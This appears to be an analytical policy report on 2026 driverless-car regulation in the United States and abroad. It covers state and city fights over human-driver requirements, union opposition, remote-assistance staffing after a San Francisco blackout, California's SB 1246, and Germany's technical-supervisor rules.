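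In 2017, the Legislature passed a temporary exception to section 1226 and has since renewed it. The exception lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approve tests and demonstrations of self-driving vehicles, but not commercial service, and a licensed person must be in the vehicle throughout. Unlike California's 2012 law, it does not let the department drop the licensed person once a company has met set conditions, so removing the driver in New York takes a new statute.

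New York City requires its own permit as well. Waymo obtained one in 2025, on condition that a driver sat behind the steering wheel at all times, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*

### Governor Hochul's proposal

In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul included a robotaxi plan in her state budget. It would have let companies apply to run pilot services with no human operator in the vehicle, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). The plan excluded New York City. Elsewhere, each municipality could choose whether to take part, the state motor vehicle department would set the terms, and each company would pay a $1 million fee.

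Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February, before either house of the Legislature had published its response to the budget. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there". Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026) quoted a political strategist, Jack O'Donnell, who said it was almost unprecedented for a governor to drop her own initiative so early. Assembly Member Karines Reyes, who had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis outright, said she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss the plan.

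Transit workers and rideshare drivers had objected to the plan, and some street safety advocates were sceptical, according to Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026). The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports, was also sceptical. The plan's defenders included the chair of the state Senate's transportation committee, business groups and disability advocates. Kevin Schwab, of an economic development organisation in central New York, argued that robotaxis could fill gaps in places with limited public transport.

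Waymo spent about $1.1 million lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying New York Pols* (Jefferson, 2026). Uber and a group it backs spent $13.8 million, mostly on a campaign to cut the cost of car insurance, and won most of what they wanted. The comparison is weak evidence for the link Jefferson draws between the two companies' spending and their results. More than four of the six months in Waymo's total came after Hochul withdrew the plan. Uber's insurance campaign did not threaten drivers' jobs, so it probably met less resistance from unions.

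Commercial pressure can also work in favour of human drivers. Uber's business depends on them, so it has reason to welcome a rule that keeps driverless competitors out. Streetsblog Empire State called Hochul's reversal good news for Uber, though that is not evidence that Uber asked for it.

### The city permit lapses

Waymo's permit in New York City covered eight cars and expired on 31 March 2026. *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive it. Waymo had sent the city's transportation department ten reports and met its officials more than 20 times. The city could end the tests by letting the permit lapse, without having to find fault with Waymo.

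By September 2026, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state. That month a new advocacy group, A Better Road Forward, began campaigning for self-driving cars with funding and advice from Waymo. Its advisers include a former speaker of the City Council and Mark Schroeder, a former head of the state motor vehicle department, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026). Schroeder said part of the job was talking to the unions that had helped defeat Hochul's plan. Waymo evidently sees those unions as a main obstacle.

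Tesla began driving Cybercabs with steering wheels and a person in the driver's seat around Manhattan and Brooklyn without a city permit. City officials learned about the cars by spotting them on the road. The transportation department told Khalifeh that the permit rules for autonomous vehicles did not apply because Tesla was testing a Level 2 system, which the human must supervise constantly.

The permit rules therefore depend on what the maker says its system is designed to do. Waymo needed approval from both the city and the state to test a Level 4 car with a trained driver, while Tesla needed neither to test a Level 2 car, even though its system relies more on the driver. A company could use this gap to gather data and build public support in New York, but not to offer driverless rides, because it would still have to keep a driver in the car.

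### Boston and the rest of Massachusetts

In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would have required commercial operators of self-driving vehicles to keep a human safety operator on board, and the city to study the vehicles. Unions also backed state bills to require a human operator. Neither the ordinance nor the bills appear to have become law. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) stated in September 2026 that no other American city had proposed or passed a measure like the one in Minneapolis. Boston had proposed one, but the statement is consistent with the ordinance not having passed.

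The more consequential dispute was over a state proposal to legalise driverless ride services. Governor Maura Healey's administration planned to include it in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill meant to attract investment, but dropped it in spring 2026 after the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, met labour leaders. Some were from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on reporting by the *Boston Globe*.

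Paley's statement was vaguer. He said the state had to hear from labour, employers and innovators, and would continue those conversations. But the episode closely resembles Hochul's withdrawal a few weeks or months earlier. In both states, a governor who wanted to attract a new industry backed down before legislators had voted on driverless cars.

Drivers' unions continued to oppose Waymo in October, rallying in neighbouring Cambridge, where several groups warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*).

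### Minneapolis: a driver paid at least the minimum wage

Minnesota has no rules specific to self-driving vehicles. Its legislators agreed in spring 2026 that the state needed some but disagreed about safety and the effect on the local economy, and passed none. Waymo had been testing fewer than ten cars in the Minneapolis area, all with a human in the driver's seat, and planned to eventually offer rides without one.

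In September 2026, four of the 13 members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed an ordinance to prevent that. It would have required companies to get a city licence and put a human "safety monitor", paid at least the minimum wage, in each vehicle. The monitor would in effect have been a safety driver, required to hold a driver's licence, sit in the driver's seat and have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator.

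The sponsors cited traffic safety and the jobs of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers (Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). The requirement would have begun in October 2027. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that supporters said this would give the city time to study the vehicles. They did not describe the driver requirement as temporary, to end after a set number of safe miles.

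The council approved the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his decision to veto it the next day, according to Longworth (2026), in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. Frey's office had called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would provoke the state into overriding the city. He wanted the state to take the lead. On 15 October, the council voted 7–5 to override the veto, two short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

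Waymo also said the ordinance was effectively a ban. It was probably right, though it had an interest in saying so. A company might pay for a driver in every car while testing, as Waymo was already doing in Minneapolis, but it would have little reason to run a commercial service that way. A vehicle without manual controls could not have complied.

The ordinance might not have lasted even if Frey had signed it. Minnesota does not expressly bar city rules, as Texas does, but it was unclear whether its cities had the legal authority to regulate driverless cars. The sponsors promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). That same week, the council in neighboring St. Paul was more cautious and asked its planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

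### Washington, D.C. keeps its driver

Since its Autonomous Vehicle Act of 2012, the District of Columbia has allowed a vehicle to drive itself on public roads only if someone sits in the control seat, ready to take over at any moment. That requirement survived 2026 because a council committee voted on 12 November to reject a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis, according to Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

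Charles Allen, who wrote the bill and chairs the committee, had offered labour substantial concessions. His final version would have given rideshare drivers, and contractors who repair the vehicles, the right to organise and bargain collectively. It would also have capped each operator's fleet at 200 vehicles and let a city agency limit remote operators' hours and how many vehicles each handled (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

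Allen published that version only two days before the vote, which left him little time to win support. Political opinion had also turned against him. In October, Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, wrote that the city faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" (reprinted by the blogger Prince Of Petworth, 2026, in *JLG*). The council's debate covered both job losses and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

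### A national union campaign

*Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (Williams, 2026) reports that labour groups blocked proposals favourable to self-driving vehicle developers in at least eight states between January and early May 2026. The groups had ties to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The article names New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Massachusetts fits the description but may not be among the other four. A Teamsters spokesperson said the union would fight "any dangerous AV bills" that lack "human operator requirements" and local control.

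Saying that unions "blocked" these bills may give them too much credit. Most bills fail, often because legislators never make time for them, and both unions and industry have reasons to exaggerate labour's influence. New York and Massachusetts are better evidence of that influence than a count of failed bills, because in both states a governor had committed to the idea, or was about to, and then backed down after hearing from labour.

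The unions have been much better at stopping laws than at getting them passed. In California and Colorado, legislators voted by large majorities to require a human in the cab of heavy self-driving trucks, as the unions wanted, but the governors vetoed the bills. The unions' strength alone doesn't easily explain this difference.

### The advantage of the existing rule

| Place | Rule already in force | Change proposed | Outcome |
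|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Statute requires a driver | Statute allowing driverless pilots | Withdrawn, February 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Statute requires a driver | Statute allowing driverless taxis | Rejected in committee, November 2026 |
| Minneapolis | No driver requirement | Ordinance requiring a driver | Vetoed, October 2026 |
| Colorado, heavy trucks | No driver requirement | Statute requiring a driver | Vetoed, May 2025 and May 2026 |
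| California, heavy trucks | DMV regulation bans them | DMV regulation allowing them | Adopted, April 2026 |

Robotaxi companies failed to get the new laws they needed in New York and Washington. Supporters of requiring a human driver also failed to get the new laws they needed in Minneapolis and Colorado. Truck companies in California needed only a decision by the DMV, which they got.

A new state law usually has to pass a committee, two chambers and a governor, and opponents can block it at any of these steps. If a bill had an independent 70 percent chance at each step, its chance of becoming law would be about 24 percent (0.7⁴). An agency that was 70 percent likely to favour the same change could make it with a single decision. The real gap is smaller, because a popular bill tends to do well at every step, but the extra steps still make change less likely, which helps whichever side prefers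 the existing law.

Opponents of a bill also rarely have to defeat it in public. Hochul's plan ended before either house had voted, and the Massachusetts provision ended before the governor had put it in a bill. An agency that has begun a formal rulemaking cannot so easily let a proposal lapse. It must take comments and answer them, and opponents who lose have to go to court, as the Teamsters did in California.

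An expiry date can put the burden of persuasion on whichever side wants a provision to continue. New York City's permission to test ran out on a fixed day, so Waymo had to persuade the city to act. Colorado's 2026 bill would have put that burden on supporters of its driver requirement, which would have ended in 2031 unless legislators renewed it. A legislature that wants a human-presence rule to last should therefore give the rule no end date and put one on every exception.

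Legislators can still repeal a statute that requires a driver. Many other states have passed laws that allow driverless cars, and California's 2012 law had no listed opposition. An existing requirement mainly helps people who are organised enough to defend it, as New York's taxi drivers and transit workers are. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, June 2026) attributed the company's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Waymo was by then operating in ten other American cities, but that competition had not led New York to change its rule.

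A statute is also an inflexible way to protect an oversight mandate. California's DMV had the power to drop its safety driver requirement in 2018, but also to take away Cruise's permission to operate without a driver. New York's motor vehicle department has no such choice, because state law always requires a driver. If the Legislature repeals that requirement without giving an agency the power to restore it, New York could go from one of the strictest regimes in the country to one of the loosest.

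### What delay costs, and whom these rules protect

Critics of the driver requirement argue that it leads to avoidable deaths. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by technology companies, said that New Yorkers deserved the "same proven protections" as people in Arizona, California and Texas, as Kachwala reported for Reuters. In July 2026, a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner and prominent sceptic of robotaxis, published a report that found Waymo's cars less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. The team withdrew the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The corrected version supports the critics' argument, as it found 62 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*.

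If that figure held in New York, the harm from delay would depend on how many human-driven trips robotaxis replaced. Goldman Sachs projects that robotaxis will have about 8 percent of the American rideshare market by 2030. If they took 8 percent of for-hire mileage in New York City, injury crashes involving for-hire cars would fall by about 5 percent (0.08 × 0.62). That would prevent some injuries every year, but far fewer than the headline figure suggests. Trips that replaced a subway ride or a walk would add traffic instead of removing a human driver. Hochul's withdrawn plan would have prevented even fewer injuries in its early years, because it covered only pilots outside the city.

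Waiting also has a benefit, because New York can use the evidence that other cities are producing at their own risk. Waymo has not carried passengers without a driver through a New York winter, and unions say that robotaxis cope badly with severe weather and disrupted traffic. Schwartz now expects the cars to eventually prove safer than professional drivers. He worries more about what happens when ten companies compete for the same streets and some are less careful than Waymo.

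Delay also harms blind passengers who have service dogs. Human drivers sometimes refuse them, according to Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind, whom Jefferson quotes. A robotaxi would not, and one with a safety driver might not either, since the driver would have no say over who got in. The driver requirement harms these passengers by keeping the service from starting.

Supporters of these rules say openly that they want to protect jobs. Bhairavi Desai, president of the Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that self-driving cars threatened the job itself, whereas Uber had threatened only its conditions. The Minneapolis sponsors also cited safety, but the reported terms of their ordinance did more to protect employment. Those terms included a minimum wage and a driver's licence requirement, although the Uber crash in Tempe had shown that a licensed and trained driver can still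 fail to watch the road. A rule designed mainly for safety would have addressed training, fatigue and inattention, and set out what evidence could end the requirement.

The Minneapolis rule would have protected drivers' jobs indirectly, by keeping robotaxis away. Few rideshare drivers would have become paid monitors, because few companies would have launched a service that needed them. New York's statute has the same effect. It protects passengers and pedestrians from any new dangers of driverless cars but leaves them exposed to the ordinary dangers of human driving. It protects drivers' livelihoods whether or not driverless cars are safer, so better crash statistics are no reason for the unions to give it up.

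## Remote operators: the human role that remained

New York's statute requires a person in the car. In states that allow cars without a driver, robotaxi companies still employ people who help their vehicles remotely. Texas and Arizona do not require such staff. California has required them since it first allowed driverless tests in 2018, and it changed their duties twice in 2026, by regulation in April and by statute in September.

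### What happens when a vehicle sends a request

The fullest public accounts of this work date from February and March 2026, when seven companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Waymo's letter, which Markey's office published together with Aurora's, explains how a request runs:

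1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, and sends a question. It may do this even when it could proceed without an answer.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who holds the company's certificate for that kind of task. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether the car is empty, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The ADS keeps driving while the agent looks at the scene, and it usually resolves the question before the agent replies.
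4. If it still needs the advice, the ADS compares it with what the sensors detect and then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, probably from a different vehicle.

Remote operators reply within seconds on average. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

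All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin that shows the limits of that safeguard. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

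An ADS can reject a remote operator's suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. When it sends the operator a question because it cannot classify the scene, it has no such check on the answer. In Austin the software had stopped correctly, and a human mistake set the car moving again. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

### Advice or driving?

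Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that such agents are drivers in a real sense. He reasons that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. He suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help, then returns to Level 4.

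Waymo replies that its software does all the real-time driving and that the agent's advice is just one input. Koopman answers that an accelerator pedal has also been just one input to a computer for decades.

The school bus case supports Koopman's main point, because the agent made a judgement that a human driver would have made by looking through the windscreen. His suggestion about Level 2 is weaker, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road continuously and control the brakes, and Waymo's agents do neither. If a regulator accepted his reading, nobody would be doing the Level 2 driver's job while a car waited for advice.

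Some companies let remote staff do more than give advice. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained American staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

In California, the label decides which duties apply. The 2018 rules required a link through which a trained remote operator could learn the vehicle's location and status and talk to passengers, but they did not distinguish between advising and driving. The April 2026 rules define the two roles separately:

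| Duty since April 2026 | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Any valid driver's licence, including a foreign one | Valid for the type of vehicle, held for three years, with a clean record |
| Training | For each assigned task | For each assigned task |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |
| Limit on working hours | None | For heavy trucks only, 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour period |

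People who drive robotaxis remotely have no limit on their hours, which is odd because California's taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving, as the California State Assembly briefing points out.

Waymo already asks its agents for five years of clean driving history, so treating them as remote drivers would require little change under the April rules. The September statute would have a larger effect, because it requires remote drivers to be in the United States from July 2028. If Koopman's view prevailed, Waymo could then no longer use its overseas agents for California cars. His argument is easier to make under the DMV's definition of a remote driver, which is someone who performs "part or all" of the driving in real time, than under the statute's, which mentions braking, steering, acceleration and changing gear.

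Training may matter more for remote drivers than a licence does. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) studied people who drove cars remotely on public roads in Las Vegas. Their efficiency, measured as distance covered per minute, improved mainly over the first 300 kilometres and levelled off at about 400. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, driving 400 kilometres remotely would take about 25 hours. Staff who take control only as a last resort may never get that much practice on the road, so they would depend heavily on simulators and test tracks.

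The 30-second limit for answering emergency services, set by a 2024 law, also covers a voice link in the vehicle. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle or get it moved, but the deadline applies only to answering the call.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed under his questioning that some of its agents (about half, the company later specified) worked overseas. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published on 31 March, compares the companies' answers:

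| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
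| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds, or 250 from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 milliseconds | No |

The companies measured these delays themselves, and no federal rule sets a maximum. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but according to the report, nobody has established a threshold for remote assistance.

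The report overstates the importance of the extra delay from the Philippines. An additional 100 milliseconds each way adds a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds, most of which a person spends looking and deciding. Waymo notes that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Delay matters far more when a person steers remotely, and Tesla, the only company that allows this, gave no figure for its delay.

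Markey's concern about qualifications is more substantial. Waymo's overseas agents need a Philippine driving licence, which does not require knowledge of American traffic law. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules, retrains them every six months and reserves the most complex tasks for American staff. In the Austin case, the person who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against overseas agents. A licence requirement would also exclude a few of Motional's agents, who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability.

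Every company refused to disclose how often its staff help its vehicles. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said that it is of little use for judging performance, because the automated driving system resolves most requests by itself. That objection is fair when the raw count is used to measure autonomy, but outsiders cannot judge whether a company has enough staff without knowing how many requests need an answer and how long each takes. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of staff to vehicles, although the same letter gives the number of each.

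California's new reports on immobilised vehicles will not fill this gap, because they leave out cars that an assistant gets moving with advice alone.

Both Republicans and Democrats have raised concerns about remote staff. Buddy Carter, a Republican representative, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate Waymo's Philippine operation, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry and said he was preparing a bill that would cover remote assistance workers' location and qualifications, delays in remote assistance, and reporting duties, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote staff for heavy vehicles to be based in the United States.

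### Why average staffing failed in San Francisco

Waymo has 70 agents on duty for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Not every vehicle is in service at once, so each agent covers somewhat fewer in practice. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides 11,760 agent-hours a week, so each agent-hour supports about 340 miles of driving.

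Waymo gives no exact figure for how long an agent spends on a request. If we assume 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or nearly three per vehicle. That may well be enough on a normal day, because cars in different cities meet blocked lanes at different times and a shared pool of agents evens out the peaks.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo acknowledged in a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025) that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses.

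Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, including the call that was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

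A queue can build quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment and all 70 agents are free. At 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits seven and a half minutes. If the scenes are confusing and each answer takes two minutes, it waits half an hour. A car that gets its answer may reach another dark signal a few blocks later and join the queue again. With one agent for every five vehicles, or 600 for the whole fleet, the half-hour wait would fall to four minutes.

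The telephone line probably suffered for the same reason. A blackout strands cars and prompts calls from dispatchers at the same time, and the Waymo team that talks to the police also handles stranded cars.

Safety drivers would have avoided this problem, because each car would have had its own human to treat the dark signal as a four-way stop and drive on. A shared pool of remote operators is cheap because few cars normally need help at once, so it is most likely to fail when a single event affects many cars.

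Waymo said it would update its software to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). That is sensible, and probably better than hiring hundreds of people to confirm that signals are dark. But it addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests, and an earthquake, a flood or a network fault could produce others. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars in 15 American cities and that they kept encountering situations their software was not prepared to handle.

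Stopping is not a reliable fallback either. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects incidents in which vehicles reduced their own crash risk by stopping but blocked other people. In one 2023 incident, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. A minimal risk condition that poses little risk to passengers may still greatly endanger someone waiting for an ambulance.

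### Senate Bill 1246, version by version

The blackout gave California's legislators a strong argument for regulating staffing levels. Senator Dave Cortese wrote Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246), and SEIU California, part of a large service workers' union, sponsored it. The bill changed a great deal in six months:

| Version (2026) | Remote staffing | Who must be in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | At least one assistant or driver for every three robotaxis | All remote staff |
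| 18 May | At least one for every five | All remote staff |
| 30 September, as signed | No ratio; enough capacity for the planned peak, and an immediate response | Remote drivers only |

The March version also required all remote staff to hold a California licence and technicians to reach an incident within ten minutes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). Opponents pointed out that some Californian highways run for more than 60 miles between exits. The May version dropped the ten-minute limit and required the DMV to set maximum response times. The Senate passed it 27–9 on 27 May.

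A required ratio of remote agents to vehicles would have been expensive, so the industry had good reason to fight it. At $35 an hour, one agent for every three vehicles costs $11.67 per vehicle-hour, compared with about 82 cents at Waymo's ratio of one to 43. Even one agent for every five vehicles would have required more than eight times Waymo's number of agents per vehicle.

The research behind the ratio also gave it little support. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people supervise automated vehicles best when they watch about five, and can cope with up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tend to mistake normal driving for a problem and intervene needlessly, which counts against the bill's original ratio. But the study tested continuous monitoring, while Waymo's agents only answer requests, so it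 is better evidence for how to organise monitoring than for how many people should answer requests.

In June, the committee's analysis recommended removing the ratio. It argued that the technology would keep improving and that legislators should first see how companies coped with the 30-second rule. It also advised against requiring assistants to hold an American licence, because they do not drive. SEIU argued that the new jobs should be in the United States because the vehicles were replacing human drivers there. As with the truck bills, the union was concerned about both safety and jobs.

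The Assembly passed the final version 65–11 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to it 28–7 the next day. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the signed text, although the summary at the top of the page still describes the one-to-three ratio.

The signed law requires each company to maintain communications capacity for the "maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperation sessions" identified in its own planning. It also requires enough staff to respond immediately whenever someone requests their support for a call or incident. In one respect this is stricter than a ratio, because a company that met a one-to-five ratio could still have left cars waiting in a blackout.

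The law has three weaknesses. The company identifies its own peak, so an optimistic plan produces a low staffing requirement. The duty to respond immediately does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts a vehicle's connection, which could easily happen in an earthquake. And the new fines do not cover understaffing. A city can seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to send a technician, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. For remote staffing, the main sanction is that the DMV may not renew or expand a robotaxi permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

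The location rule may change nothing at first, because none of the seven companies that answered Markey uses remote drivers abroad. Under the law's opening findings, anyone giving remote input to a vehicle must be in the United States, but the binding text applies this only to remote drivers, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep working. The final version also dropped a monthly count of interventions by remote staff, which would have supplied some of the information the companies refused to give Markey.

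### A weaker mandate that is getting stricter

Remote assistance is a weaker form of oversight than the safety driver it replaced, because a remote assistant can seldom catch a hazard that the ADS has missed. Better licences, shorter delays and more staff would not change that.

The remote operator's role has, however, become more demanding since 2018. California has added definitions, qualifications, a power to stop the vehicle, a deadline for answering emergency calls and, from 2028, a duty to plan for peak demand. Newsom signed SB 1246, which made the last of these changes, after vetoing two bills that would have kept a human in the cab of heavy trucks. SB 1246 probably succeeded because it doesn't require companies to put anyone back in a vehicle, so it left the industry's main saving intact.

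The requirements for the remote role are becoming stricter, but most of the new duties concern what happens once a car has stopped or someone has called for help. These duties are valuable because they make robotaxis less of a nuisance to firefighters and other traffic. They do little to make a human check the driving.

The human role could also shrink without any change in the law. Waymo told Markey that its cars were sending fewer requests per mile and that its staffing would change accordingly. A fixed ratio would have tied the number of agents to the size of the fleet. Under the signed law, a company can cut its staff as requests become rarer, and it does not have to publish the worst case it has planned for.

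## Germany, Britain, Japan and China: supervision written into the licence

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that underlies traffic law in much of Europe, is an international counterpart to New York's rule about keeping a hand on the steering wheel. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Vellinga (2019) notes that both this treaty and the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic rest on the notion of a driver. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* discusses a strict reading in which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated vehicles would break the rule.

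### How software came to count as a driver

In 2020, eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a new Article 34 bis, set out in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). It treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system (ADS). The system must comply with the country's technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how such vehicles operate. According to United Nations records, the amendment was formally proposed in January 2021 and accepted in January 2022. It took effect that July.

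The treaty still contains the sentence requiring a driver. Its meaning is unchanged for ordinary cars, but it no longer requires a human for an automated car. The eight governments said their approach "respects the Convention's substantive requirements". That description is generous, because the substance of the requirement was a human driver. Article 34 bis does not require a remote operator either, and each country decides whether anyone must watch the vehicle.

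The article applies only within the territory of a country whose own rules allow automated vehicles, so no government has to admit them because a neighbour does. That freedom probably made the change easy to accept. Repealing the driver requirement would have been clumsier, because the treaty's rules for ordinary traffic depend on it. The American House draft of January 2026 took the same approach in a bracketed line that treats the ADS as the driver.

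### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany legalised Level 4 vehicles in 2021, a year before Article 34 bis took effect. Sections 1d to 1l of its Road Traffic Act let them drive in approved operating areas. In place of the driver, the Act requires a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a natural person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it and approve its manoeuvres. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes how the work is divided between the vehicle and the supervisor.

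When the ADS reaches the limit of what it can handle, it must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights. It then sends the supervisor data about the scene and proposes manoeuvres. If the supervisor orders one that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and stay in its minimal risk condition, or return to it. It must also stop if it loses radio contact with the supervisor. The Bundestag amended the bill to let passengers deactivate the vehicle as well.

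The Act requires the vehicle to drive without constant monitoring, so the supervisor is closer to a remote assistant than to a safety driver, but has heavier duties than California's remote assistants. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the transport ministry), requires a supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible.

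After a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether the stop was necessary before letting it continue. The supervisor must also document the result. If a defect caused the stop, a human must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, it must be removed before the investigation.

These duties could be a heavy burden in an emergency that affects a whole fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. If German law had applied and each stop had counted as a minimal risk condition, investigating each one for five minutes would have taken staff about 133 hours. The rule gives a company a strong reason to build vehicles that rarely stop, but it could also keep stranded cars in the road longer.

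The supervisor is personally liable for negligently failing in these duties but, unlike a driver, does not have to disprove fault. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable regardless of fault. The Act doubled the cap on damages for personal injury to €10 million when an automated function causes the harm.

### One supervisor, several vehicles

The ordinance's section on supervisors sets no maximum number of vehicles per person. It also lets a supervisor delegate work to helpers, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade but no engineering degree. Helpers must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Those with a driving licence can also approve manoeuvres. A company could therefore put a few engineers in charge of a larger group of helpers.

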